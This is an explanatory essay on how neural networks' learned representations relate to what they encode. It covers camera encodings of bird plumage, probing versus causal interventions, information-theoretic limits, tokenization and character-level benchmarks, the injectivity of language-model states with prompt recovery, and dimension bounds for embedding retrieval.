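# How Learned Representations Relate to the World They Encode and How Their Results Are Interpreted

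## The steps between the world and a model's answer

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. People use neural networks to name the species in a photograph or to forecast the weather, and they read the output as a statement about something outside the computer. The network receives only numbers. The *domain* is the part of the world that users want the network to be about. The *encoding* is the fixed rule that turns things in the domain into input numbers. The *activations* are the numbers that the network then computes internally, and the *learned representation* is the mapping from inputs to activations produced by training.

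Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy all study how a learned representation relates to its domain and what anyone may conclude about the domain from it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who write from all three fields, concede in *Use and usability* that there may be no single definition of "representation" that satisfies even everyone in their own group.

### From feathers to pixels

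Suppose a blue tit lands on a fence and somebody photographs it, hoping to record the species and, if possible, the sex.

Sunlight reflected from a blue tit's feathers includes ultraviolet light that birds can see and people cannot. Birds see wavelengths from about 300 to 700 nanometres, while people see only from about 400. According to *Offspring plumage coloration as a condition‐dependent signal in the blue tit*, the blue tit was among the first species in which biologists documented a sex difference in ultraviolet crown colour. An ordinary camera doesn't record that difference because an internal filter blocks light outside the visible range. This loss results from the camera's design, and a different design can avoid it. In *Recording animal-view videos of the natural world using a novel camera system*, Vasas, Lowell and colleagues (2024) captured the ultraviolet by splitting the incoming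 light between two cameras, one of them with its filter replaced. In direct sunlight, their estimates of what an animal's colour receptors would register agreed closely with spectrometer readings (R² between 0.96 and 0.99).

The sensor behind the filter registers only how much light falls on each point. To get colour, most manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of tiny filters, half of them green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Each point measures one colour and software estimates the other two from neighbouring points, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates.

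Differences can also get lost within the visible range. *Himalayan black bulbuls (Hypsipetes leucocephalus niggerimus) exhibit sexual dichromatism under ultraviolet light* (Hung, Yeung and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements of 112 live birds of a kind whose sexes look the same to people. The males' beaks were slightly redder, with an average hue of 590.2 nanometres against 587.9 for the females, and a model of bird colour vision predicted that birds could tell the sexes apart by the beak, the legs and some of the feathers. A camera records light at these wavelengths, but it is far from certain that a file with three broad colour channels would preserve such a small difference in hue.

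All of this belongs to the encoding. People chose every part of it, and none of it comes from the network's training.

### From pixels to an answer

Next, software prepares the photograph for the network. *PCLM* (2026), a paper on finding small objects in images, describes the steps for CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from pictures paired with captions. Software resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a bird that spanned 40 pixels of a photograph 4,000 pixels wide now spans about two. It then rescales the colour values to run from 0 to 1 and standardises them. The network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and passes it through twelve blocks of computation. After the ninth block there are 768 numbers for every patch, or 150,528 activations in all. The network has arranged the information differently, but the resized photograph also consists of 150,528 numbers (224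 × 224 pixels with three colour values each), so the count alone does not force any information to be lost at this stage.

If *s* is the state of the domain, the whole chain runs

x = e(s), h = f(x), y = g(h),

where *x* is the input, *h* the activations and *y* the output. People fix the encoding *e*. Training fixes *f* and *g*, within a design (the patch grid, the number of blocks, the 768) that people also chose.

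Training adjusts a model's parameters through many small corrections. The parameters start with arbitrary values. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the difference. It then uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, changes all the parameters slightly, and goes on to the next example. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Nobody chooses the value of any single parameter. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes a comparable process for text, which enters a network as tokens (numbered chunks of words). After the network has tried millions of times to predict a word's neighbours, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers.

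A network for birds needs labelled examples, which again depend on human choices. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, trained a network to match 214 million images of living things with their scientific and common names and their place in the taxonomic hierarchy. They removed synonyms, provisional names and similar entries, which cut the number of distinct taxonomic entries from 1.36 million to 952,000. They also removed herbarium labels, empty camera-trap frames and human faces. Not every collection is prepared this carefully. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, worked with ecologists to check 13,450 wild-animal images from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image networks. They found that 12% of the images were mislabelled, and over 90% in some classes, so a network that scored perfectly against those labels would have been wrong about many animals.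 Many classes also overlapped or had no clear definition.

BioCLIP 2 learned more than the names in its training labels. When Gu and colleagues plotted its activations for Darwin's finches, the species lined up by beak size, which no label mentions. The original CLIP's activations do not show this ordering. Sex and life stage varied along directions roughly at right angles to the differences between species. Gu and colleagues explain the finch ordering by arguing that taxonomic labels already carry ecological information. If they are right, even this unplanned ordering depends partly on how taxonomists classify birds.

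A finch's sex, beak size and pose and the angle of the sun all help determine the pixels in a photo, but the image file doesn't list any of them. Each is a *latent variable*, a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but assume generates or explains the observations. A *feature* is a unit of the network, or more often a direction in the space of activations, that researchers take to correspond to one property of the input, such as beak size. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, are one tool for finding features. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and the sign of the result gives the prediction, say male or female. Researchers fit the probe's own parameters, w and b, on labelled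 examples and leave the network under study unchanged.

Finally, the network produces a score for each name on a list that people have supplied, and software reports the name with the highest score. If the list contains only species, the software cannot report "male" for any photograph. On a benchmark of North American birds, BioCLIP 2 got the name right 74.9% of the time without using labelled examples from the benchmark.

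A person then writes in a notebook that a male blue tit was on the fence. The score, and how often such scores have been right, give some support for the species. Nothing supports the bird being male insofar as that claim rests on the crown, because the filter blocked the ultraviolet light.

### What a representation preserves

The 150,528 activations can be called a representation of a bird even though nothing in them looks like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) treats it as a common misconception that a representation must be a copy or mirror image of its object. A thermometer is an example of a representation that relies on something other than resemblance.

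A thermometer assigns numbers to objects so that some relations among the numbers match relations among the objects. The readings preserve order, so if φ(a) is the reading of object *a*, then φ(a) > φ(b) exactly when *a* is hotter than *b*. The Celsius scale also preserves comparisons of differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Celsius readings do not preserve ratios. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two objects read 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

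Other facts are lost entirely. A stone that has lain in the sun and a stone fresh from an oven can both measure 40 degrees, and no one can tell from the number what heated them. Mathematicians call a mapping a homomorphism if it preserves relations, even if it gives different things the same value. Representations of the world rarely meet the stricter standard of an isomorphism, which also pairs each element on either side with exactly one on the other.

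Someone also has to know which relations in a model represent something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a gas modelled as billiard balls. The balls' mass and velocity represent the mass and velocity of the atoms, their colours represent nothing, and physicists may not yet know whether some of their other properties represent anything. Nearly all the properties of a trained network start out undecided in this way. Its activations stand in many relations to one another, and no designer has marked which ones correspond to relations among birds. People had to notice afterwards that the finches' positions matched their beaks.

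### Present, used, stood for

When a probe recovers a bird's sex from a network's activations, researchers may report that the network "represents sex". The phrase can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the information is present, that the network uses it, or that some state inside the network stands for it.

Information is present when the activations depend statistically on the property. By this weak standard, as Baker and colleagues remark, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A linear probe is a slightly stricter test, because the information must also be in a form that a simple reader can extract. The signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity, but not in such a form. A successful probe still shows only that the information is available, not that the network causally uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026)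 treats as well established. The information may not even come from training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that suitable networks with random parameters already let a linear reader recover, for every pair of input properties, whether both hold at once, so a probe for "blue and small" could succeed on an untrained network.

Finding out what a network uses requires interfering with it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counted one to ten black squares and rectangles without error. They fitted linear probes to read the total count from the activations of a single patch containing an object. They also used activation patching, which meant running the network on an image with two objects, running it again on an image with one, and copying part of the first run's activations into the second. If the answer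 moved from one towards two, the network was using what those activations held. In the final layers, the probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those patches changed nothing. The probes were much less accurate in the middle layers, but transplanting the patch of an object that appeared in both images was enough there to change the answer from one to two.

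The experiment used one network and very artificial pictures, with 20 image pairs for the transplants. But one clear case is enough to show that a probe's score cannot be taken as a measure of whether a network uses the information. A poor score also does not prove that information is absent, since something in the middle layers' activations changed the count even though probes did poorly there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap in human vision, where researchers could decode an object's category from many visual areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

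Showing that a system uses a state does not settle what the state represents. A region in the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey. Researchers have known this for decades but, as Baker and colleagues recount, still dispute whether the state means "frog food" or "small moving object". Both readings fit the same causal facts, but they differ on which responses are errors. When the frog snaps at a piece of cardboard, the state is mistaken only if it means "frog food".

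The same puzzle arises for a unit in a bird-recognition network that responds both to blue tits and to blue tits painted on mugs. If we consider only the information it carries, the unit tracks "blue tit or picture of one" and is never wrong. Its response to the mug counts as an error only relative to a task or purpose, and theories of content differ on where that task or purpose comes from.

### Two directions

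The relation between a model and its domain therefore poses two problems, one for each direction along the chain. The first, from the world to the representation, is to determine which differences between birds still affect the activations after the filter, the sensor, the resizing and the training. People can study this in experiments by changing the bird or the light and recording how the activations change.

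Going from the representation back to the world means working out what a person can justifiably conclude about the bird from a given state or answer. Philosophers of science call studying a stand-in to learn about the thing itself, as a doctor does with an X-ray, surrogative reasoning. Running the chain backwards is not enough, because many situations lead to the same numbers, as the two stones do, and a network may reach right answers by a route quite unlike the process that produced its data. For that reason, Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the domain, which then need evidence from outside the model. For the black bulbuls, that evidence was DNA from blood samples, which Hung and colleagues used to establish which of their birds were male before they compared any colours.

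## What the input encoding lets a learner tell apart

If a male and a female blue tit differ only in the ultraviolet color of their feathers, photographs of them taken with an ordinary camera in the same pose and light will contain identical numbers, apart from random sensor noise. Any network that receives these images computes the same activations and gives the same answer for both birds, so whether it answers "male" or "female", it is wrong about one of them.

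The same argument applies to every encoding. An encoding *e* sorts the possible states of the domain into groups, with *s* and *s′* in the same group if e(s) = e(s′). Whatever functions *f* and *g* the network computes, states in the same group produce the same activations and the same output, so the argument covers networks of any size after any amount of training. If a network draws random numbers, its output may differ between runs, but the probability of each output is the same for every state in the group.

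A learner can still make the best guess for each group. Write *t* for the target, the property that someone wants to predict, and P(t | x) for how often each value of the target occurs among states with code *x*. The best possible accuracy is

Σₓ P(x) · maxₜ P(t | x).

More training examples improve the estimate of P(t | x) but don't change P(t | x) itself. Grouping cases under one input does no harm if they all have the same target. Both tits belong to one species, so a network that only has to name the species doesn't need the missing ultraviolet.

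### How much information gets through

Information theory measures the loss in bits. The entropy H(t) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone looks at the code, and for a fair coin it is one bit. The mutual information I(t; x) = H(t) − H(t | x) is the average amount by which the code reduces that uncertainty. If a network computes its activations *h* from *x* alone, then

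I(t; h) ≤ I(t; x).

This is the data processing inequality. Processing a code can preserve or lose information about the target but can't add any. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, mutual information depends only on probabilities, so a step that only renames the codes leaves mutual information unchanged, while a step that merges codes can't increase it. At best, a learned representation loses nothing relevant, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats I(t; h) ≈ I(t; x) as a natural criterion for a useful representation.

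Processing can still reduce the impact of noise and make a calculation tractable, but no amount of it can replace sufficient data (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). The two-camera system of Vasas and colleagues does not violate the inequality, because it recorded more light and so changed *x* itself.

### An example with three bits

Suppose a state of the domain consists of three bits, a, b and c. Bits a and c are independent fair coins. The target is "a or c", which is 1 unless both are 0. The encoding records a and b but not c, so the eight states share four codes.

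| Code (a, b) | Target if c = 0 | Target if c = 1 | Chance of target 1 if b is unrelated to c | Chance of target 1 if b agrees with c 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Let b be a fair coin unrelated to c. Half the time a is 1, so the target is certain to be 1. The other half of the time the target equals c, and the code contains no information about c, so any guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, no matter how many examples the learner has. The target is 1 three times in four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Given the code, a full bit of uncertainty remains half the time, which averages 0.5 bits, so the code supplies 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the target.

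Ignoring the code and always answering 1 would also score 75%, so the 0.311 bits don't improve accuracy here. They separate the cases where the answer is certain from those where both answers are equally likely, which a plain accuracy score doesn't measure.

If b agrees with c 90% of the time, a learner can answer 1 when a is 1 and otherwise copy b, for an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%. The mutual information rises to 0.577 bits. The encoding still omits c, and the learner does better only because b usually matches c. Similarly, a network might tell male blue tits from females in ordinary photographs if the sexes happened to differ in something visible, such as where they perch.

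If the agreement between b and c then falls to 10% in use, the same rule scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, which is worse than always answering 1. The code is still as informative as before, at 0.577 bits, and a rule that copied the opposite of b would score 95%. The original rule fails because it depended on a regularity in the training data that no longer holds in use. Researchers call this kind of difference a distribution shift.

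### From letters to tokens

Language models receive text as tokens, and most get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text. In a text consisting of "then" five times, "hen" three times and "ten" twice, the most frequent pair is e+n, with ten occurrences, so the first merge creates the token "en". Now h+en is the most frequent pair, with eight occurrences, and becomes "hen". The third merge joins t and "hen" into "then".

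If the single letters t, h, e and n have the numbers 1 to 4, the new tokens "en", "hen" and "then" get 5, 6 and 7. The tokenizer, the software that splits the text, then turns "then" into 7, "hen" into 6 and "ten" into 1, 5. The number 7 doesn't indicate that the word contains an h or that it shares three letters with "hen". The network first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers that starts out arbitrary and that training adjusts. It never receives the tokenizer's table that relates 7 to t-h-e-n.

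Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and differ from one tokenizer to another. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that tokenizers split "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four to nine pieces.

All of this hides the letters without losing them. The tokenizer can turn 7 back into "then", so different texts have different codes and no group contains more than one text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, note that a deterministic, reversible tokenization preserves the total entropy of the text. Some other steps in preparing text do lose information. The "uncased" version of the language model BERT first converts everything to lower case, so "Polish" and "polish" become the same input. Only the surrounding words can then help a network tell them apart, much as b helped with c.

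### How models learn to spell

A language model would have to work out the spelling of each token from how people use it. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, investigated how this happens by training small models on altered text. They then trained a probe to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, and matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter because long tokens are more likely to contain any letter. Guessing scores 50%. Their main model reached 66.7% on ordinary English, and GPT-J, a larger public model, reached 84.0%.

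One source of spelling knowledge is the tokenizer's merge rules. Suppose a word begins with "abcd". If the rule for b+c ranks above the rule for c+d, the tokenizer splits these letters into "a" and "bcd". If the ranking is reversed, it splits them into "ab" and "cd". The letters at the edges of tokens therefore affect which tokens tend to appear next to each other. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter at random, which removed all English regularities, and applied their own merge rules. The probe still scored 62.4%, but its score dropped to 50.1% when they also replaced the resulting tokens with random ones of the same length.

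English spelling is another source, because it restricts which letters can follow others within a word. Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters regardless of merge rules, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 50.1% on blocks that start a word and 80.3% on later blocks.

Meaning and grammar also help. Words that begin with "sl", such as "slip" and "slide", often have related meanings, and many words ending in "ly" are adverbs. A model trained on whole words as tokens scored 61.2%, but only 50.0% after Sato and Sasano consistently replaced each word with a random string. This kept the sentences' grammar and meaning but broke their connection with spelling. Stripping endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" from the training text reduced the score from 61.2% to 57.3%.

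These models were small, and Sato and Sasano could not rule out that some of the knowledge came from word lists or spelling rules in the training text. The training text of larger models presumably contains many of both.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for this knowledge in 16 public models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put a word into a sentence that merely mentions it, and trained linear probes on the word's own tokens to predict its first, last and most frequent letters. In all 16 models, the probes did better than predictors that used only surface facts such as the word's length. Roughly 70% of that advantage was already in the embeddings, and it did not grow reliably with model size.

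A second signal, which appears where the model is about to answer a question about the word, did grow with model size. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a probe for the last letter did worse at the answer position than at the word itself (25.7 points above the surface predictors, against 30.7). In a model with 14 billion, it did better there (43.4 against 34.4). Only the later layers showed this growth. Acharya and colleagues do not know whether those layers compute something new, combine information from several tokens or only rearrange it into a form that a linear probe can read. The probes may also have identified some word endings from tokens seen in training, since a held-out word could end in the same token as a training word.

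The same experiments show how easily a probe can mislead. In the first version of a letter-counting task, longer words tended to have higher counts, because a short word rarely contains the same letter three times. Only 2 of the 16 models beat predictors that used such shortcuts. Acharya and colleagues then redesigned the task so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter revealed almost nothing about the count, and 14 models beat the predictors.

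### Tests of character-level skill

Counting letters has little practical use, so *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) has ten tasks based on things people might ask for. Models had to apply ciphers, rewrite DNA sequences, mask digits in card numbers, and read game boards drawn with characters, where one token can cover several squares. The tasks require little reasoning beyond keeping track of characters. The main results come from 1,700 test items.

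| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rewrite DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32% | 97% | 0% |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 34% | 94% | 30% |
| Apply and undo ciphers | 25% | 40% | 0% |

Unlike GPT-4, GPT-5 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Hou and colleagues found that large reasoning models split tokens into separate characters in these chains, which turns a hidden property of a token into text that the model can process. This takes many more tokens. On the Gomoku boards, GPT-5 used 11,618 tokens and GPT-4 used 472. GPT-5 is also a newer and generally stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini allows a better comparison because users can set its reasoning effort. It found 42% of the diagonal lines at low effort and 97% at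 high effort. But a model with 7 billion parameters did best on the biological sequences with about 2,048 tokens of reasoning and got worse with more.

Even GPT-5's low score on the ciphers is less bad than it looks. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right, and GPT-5's answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026), a second benchmark, examined the role of the tokenizer more directly. It tested eight public models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Tokenizers have few ready-made tokens for random strings, so they cut these strings into shorter pieces, which conceal fewer letters. The random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token, against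 3.2 for English.

Larni and colleagues also report that accuracy in counting a word's characters, for models answering without extended reasoning, fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This is weaker evidence for their explanation because words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to count anyway. The comparison of English with random strings avoids this problem because the lengths match. The models also almost always gave the right length for one-token words, even though the encoding of a single token doesn't show any of its letters, perhaps because these are mostly common words whose length is easy to learn.

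The hardest task in the benchmark was to copy the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded in 6.75% of cases. To find the 1,500th character, a model has to add up the lengths of hundreds of tokens, and its input doesn't include those lengths.

Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026. The largest model in SyntaxBench has 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. GPT-5's results already show that a large model that can reason at length can do character tasks despite tokenization, though quick answers can still be wrong. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that in September 2026 ChatGPT's voice feature miscounted the e's in "seventeen" as three and repeated that number after several corrections. An OpenAI employee explained that the feature was running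 an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. The voice feature had just spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, so tokenization alone can't explain the mistake.

### Rebuilding words from single characters

Tokenizer vocabularies also include single letters, so researchers can feed a trained model the same text one character at a time. This exposes the spelling but breaks up the words, and the model has rarely received ordinary text in that form. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell only 3.5 percentage points from 96.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell 2.3 from 95.6%, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell 35.8 from 88.6%.

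Yang and colleagues compared each model's activations at each character with the model's token embeddings and listed the five closest tokens. They then measured the share of the text's usual tokens that appeared in those lists. At the best layer, the share was 96.8% for Gemma, 53.8% for Qwen and 69.9% for Llama. The networks had rebuilt many of the word tokens that the input no longer contained, which Yang and colleagues call *word recovery*.

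They also tested whether the models use the rebuilt words. Each token has a direction in activation space, and they subtracted the part of the activations along the rebuilt word's direction. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started in later layers. In another test, they stopped the characters of a word from exchanging information in the first five layers, and the models rebuilt fewer words. Blocking this exchange from the early layers onwards also lowered accuracy.

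Together these interventions are good evidence that the models depend on word recovery. But the recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy different models lose. Qwen, for example, recovered the smallest share of tokens and lost the least accuracy. Within a model family, stronger recovery in the early layers goes with smaller losses, but Yang and colleagues could not find a single design feature that explains the differences between families.

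### Lost or hard to reach

A network can't directly read the blue tit's crown or the letters in "then", for different reasons. The camera gives the same code to birds whose crowns differ, so no later step can recover the difference from the code alone. The tokenizer does give different words different codes, but the letters are hard to decode from them. To tell which problem they have, researchers can compare the codes for pairs of states that differ in the relevant property. If the codes are always the same, a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning won't help, and the researchers need a new encoding or another source of evidence.

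Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to decode a message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain message, although a person or a learning algorithm can predict the label far more easily from the plain one. The paper therefore defines *usable information* as what a limited set of predictors can extract. Processing the message, for example by decrypting it, can increase its usable information. This also explains why learned representations are useful even though, by the data processing inequality, they can't add information to their input. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), BERT's representations provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence, but are much more useful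 to the models that build on them.

Wang and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the input encoding. They trained pairs of models of equal size on approximately the same amount of text. One model in each pair read ordinary tokens, and the other read bytes, the units in which computers store text (usually one per English letter). On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word manipulation, the token models' scores rose from 70% at 200 million parameters to 81% at 3 billion, while the byte models scored over 99% at every size. The byte models also performed more computation on the same text and had a modified training method, so being able to read the letters doesn't account for the whole gap.

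In October 2026, LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a method for converting trained token models to bytes with less than 1% of the usual training, while largely preserving their performance. But bytes make sequences about four times as long, and when Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model with the same amount of computation, the token models predicted text better.

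## What a network's layers keep, lose and leave unused

A tokenizer gives different texts different codes, but the layers of a language model contain steps that could turn different codes into the same one. Normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and rescales the result, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out identical. Researchers have therefore often assumed that language models discard part of their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens with text.

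### A different state for every prompt

The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. Such a model computes a list of activations for each token, the token's *state*, and revises it in every layer. An operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The model predicts the next token from the state of the last token in the prompt. If r(s; θ) is that last state for a prompt *s* and parameters θ, then with probability one

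s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property *injective*.

The vocabulary and the maximum length must be finite, and every network component must be real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness that rules out kinks and jumps. The parameters must start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

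Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the squared distance between two prompts' last states as a function of the parameters. The function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. A single setting of the parameters that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. They construct one by finding the first position where the prompts differ and setting an attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the token there. The settings that give both prompts the same last state therefore have no volume, and a random draw of the parameters has probability zero of hitting them. Since the number of prompts is finite, the same holds for all pairs at once.

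The probability of a merge is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A gradient step is itself a real-analytic map, and except on a set with no volume, it stretches and bends the parameter space without flattening any region. It therefore can't squeeze a region that has volume into the bad set, which has none.

An engineer can make two different prompts produce the same state by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. The theorem also concerns exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each takes 16 bits. Each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Possible prompts longer than roughly 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible states, so some of them must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are random strings of tokens, though.

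In ordinary text, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts that produced the same last-token state. They compared 100,000 prompts from the web, Wikipedia and collections of computer code, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared all the results. They found no collisions among these more than 343 billion pairs per model.

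### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its states. It needs one layer's states at every position, not just the last position. Since each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, SIPIT can recover the tokens from left to right. For example, if the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "ab", SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "a" reproduces the first stored state. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac" and finds that only "ab" reproduces the second. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials. In practice it takes far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients to pick promising candidates. On compressed versions of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

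SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden states of the small model GPT-2 without an error, even though a tenth of the prompts consisted of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes. A company that stores or transmits these states is therefore in effect handling its users' text. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone should also be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

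In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower method that makes it easier to see where recovery fails. It uses gradient descent to adjust the numbers in the unknown token's embedding until the model produces the stored state, then tests the real tokens nearest to the result one by one. The method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web texts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer candidate list, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list recovered about 84%.

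Most of the method's failures involved frequent function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions. It recovered content words almost perfectly. Mistakes are easy to detect because a wrong token does not reproduce the stored state. By the end of a text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger in failed recoveries than in successful ones. On the same 100 texts, SIPIT made no errors and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the more accurate version of the gradient method.

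### Complete but hard to read

Both algorithms use a full copy of the model and run it again for every guess. A linear probe can't do that, so injectivity is little help to it. The theorem holds even for a randomly initialised network before any training, so a state can identify its prompt uniquely without being organised in any useful way.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1. The state determines whether they differ, but a linear readout can't report this correctly for every state. Such a readout computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "yes" if the result is positive. To answer "yes" for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To answer "no" for (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and c satisfy both.

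A layer that appends the product ab to the state adds no information. But a linear reader can now compute whether the numbers differ, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when they do and 0 when they don't.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a language model, the cause isn't missing information. They are right about any property that the text itself determines, apart from the effects of rounding. But a network's later layers, like a probe, can do only limited computation, and information they can't extract from a state can't contribute to the model's answer.

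### How many answers one vector can support

Search systems often read representations in a simple way, by comparing dot products. A model turns each document and each query into a vector, and the system returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector (multiply matching entries and add up the results). If each vector is a single number and each of 1,000 documents gets a different one, the mapping is injective. But a positive query ranks the documents from the largest number to the smallest, and a negative query reverses the order. When *k* = 2, the system can therefore return only two of the 499,500 possible pairs of documents.

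In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions a system needs for every group of k documents out of n to be the top k results for some query. They scaled all vectors to length one and required every relevant document to score at least 2m higher than every irrelevant one, where m is the margin.

This requirement forces the query vectors apart. Take two groups, with document i only in the first and document j only in the second. Moving from the first group's query to the second's must change the difference between the scores of i and j from at least +2m to at most −2m, a change of 4m. The vectors of two documents are never more than 2 apart, so the query vectors must be at least 2m apart. Balls of radius m around all the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + m. In d dimensions,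 volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + m)/m)^d balls. With C(n, k) for the number of groups, this gives

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m).

For n = 1,000, k = 2 and m = 0.1, there are 499,500 groups. Dividing the natural logarithm of 499,500 (13.12) by that of 11 (2.40) gives 5.47, so d must be at least six. A margin of 0.1 here means a gap of 0.2 between scores. If the whole gap were 0.1, m would be 0.05 and the minimum would be five dimensions.

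The bound of six dimensions rises only to 17 for a billion documents, but it is a minimum, and Weller and colleagues found that training needs many more. They used gradient descent to adjust the vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of documents was the top result for its own query. For 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound of 4. They fitted a cubic curve to such results and extrapolated that 4,096 dimensions, about the most used in research embeddings, would no longer be enough at 250 million documents.

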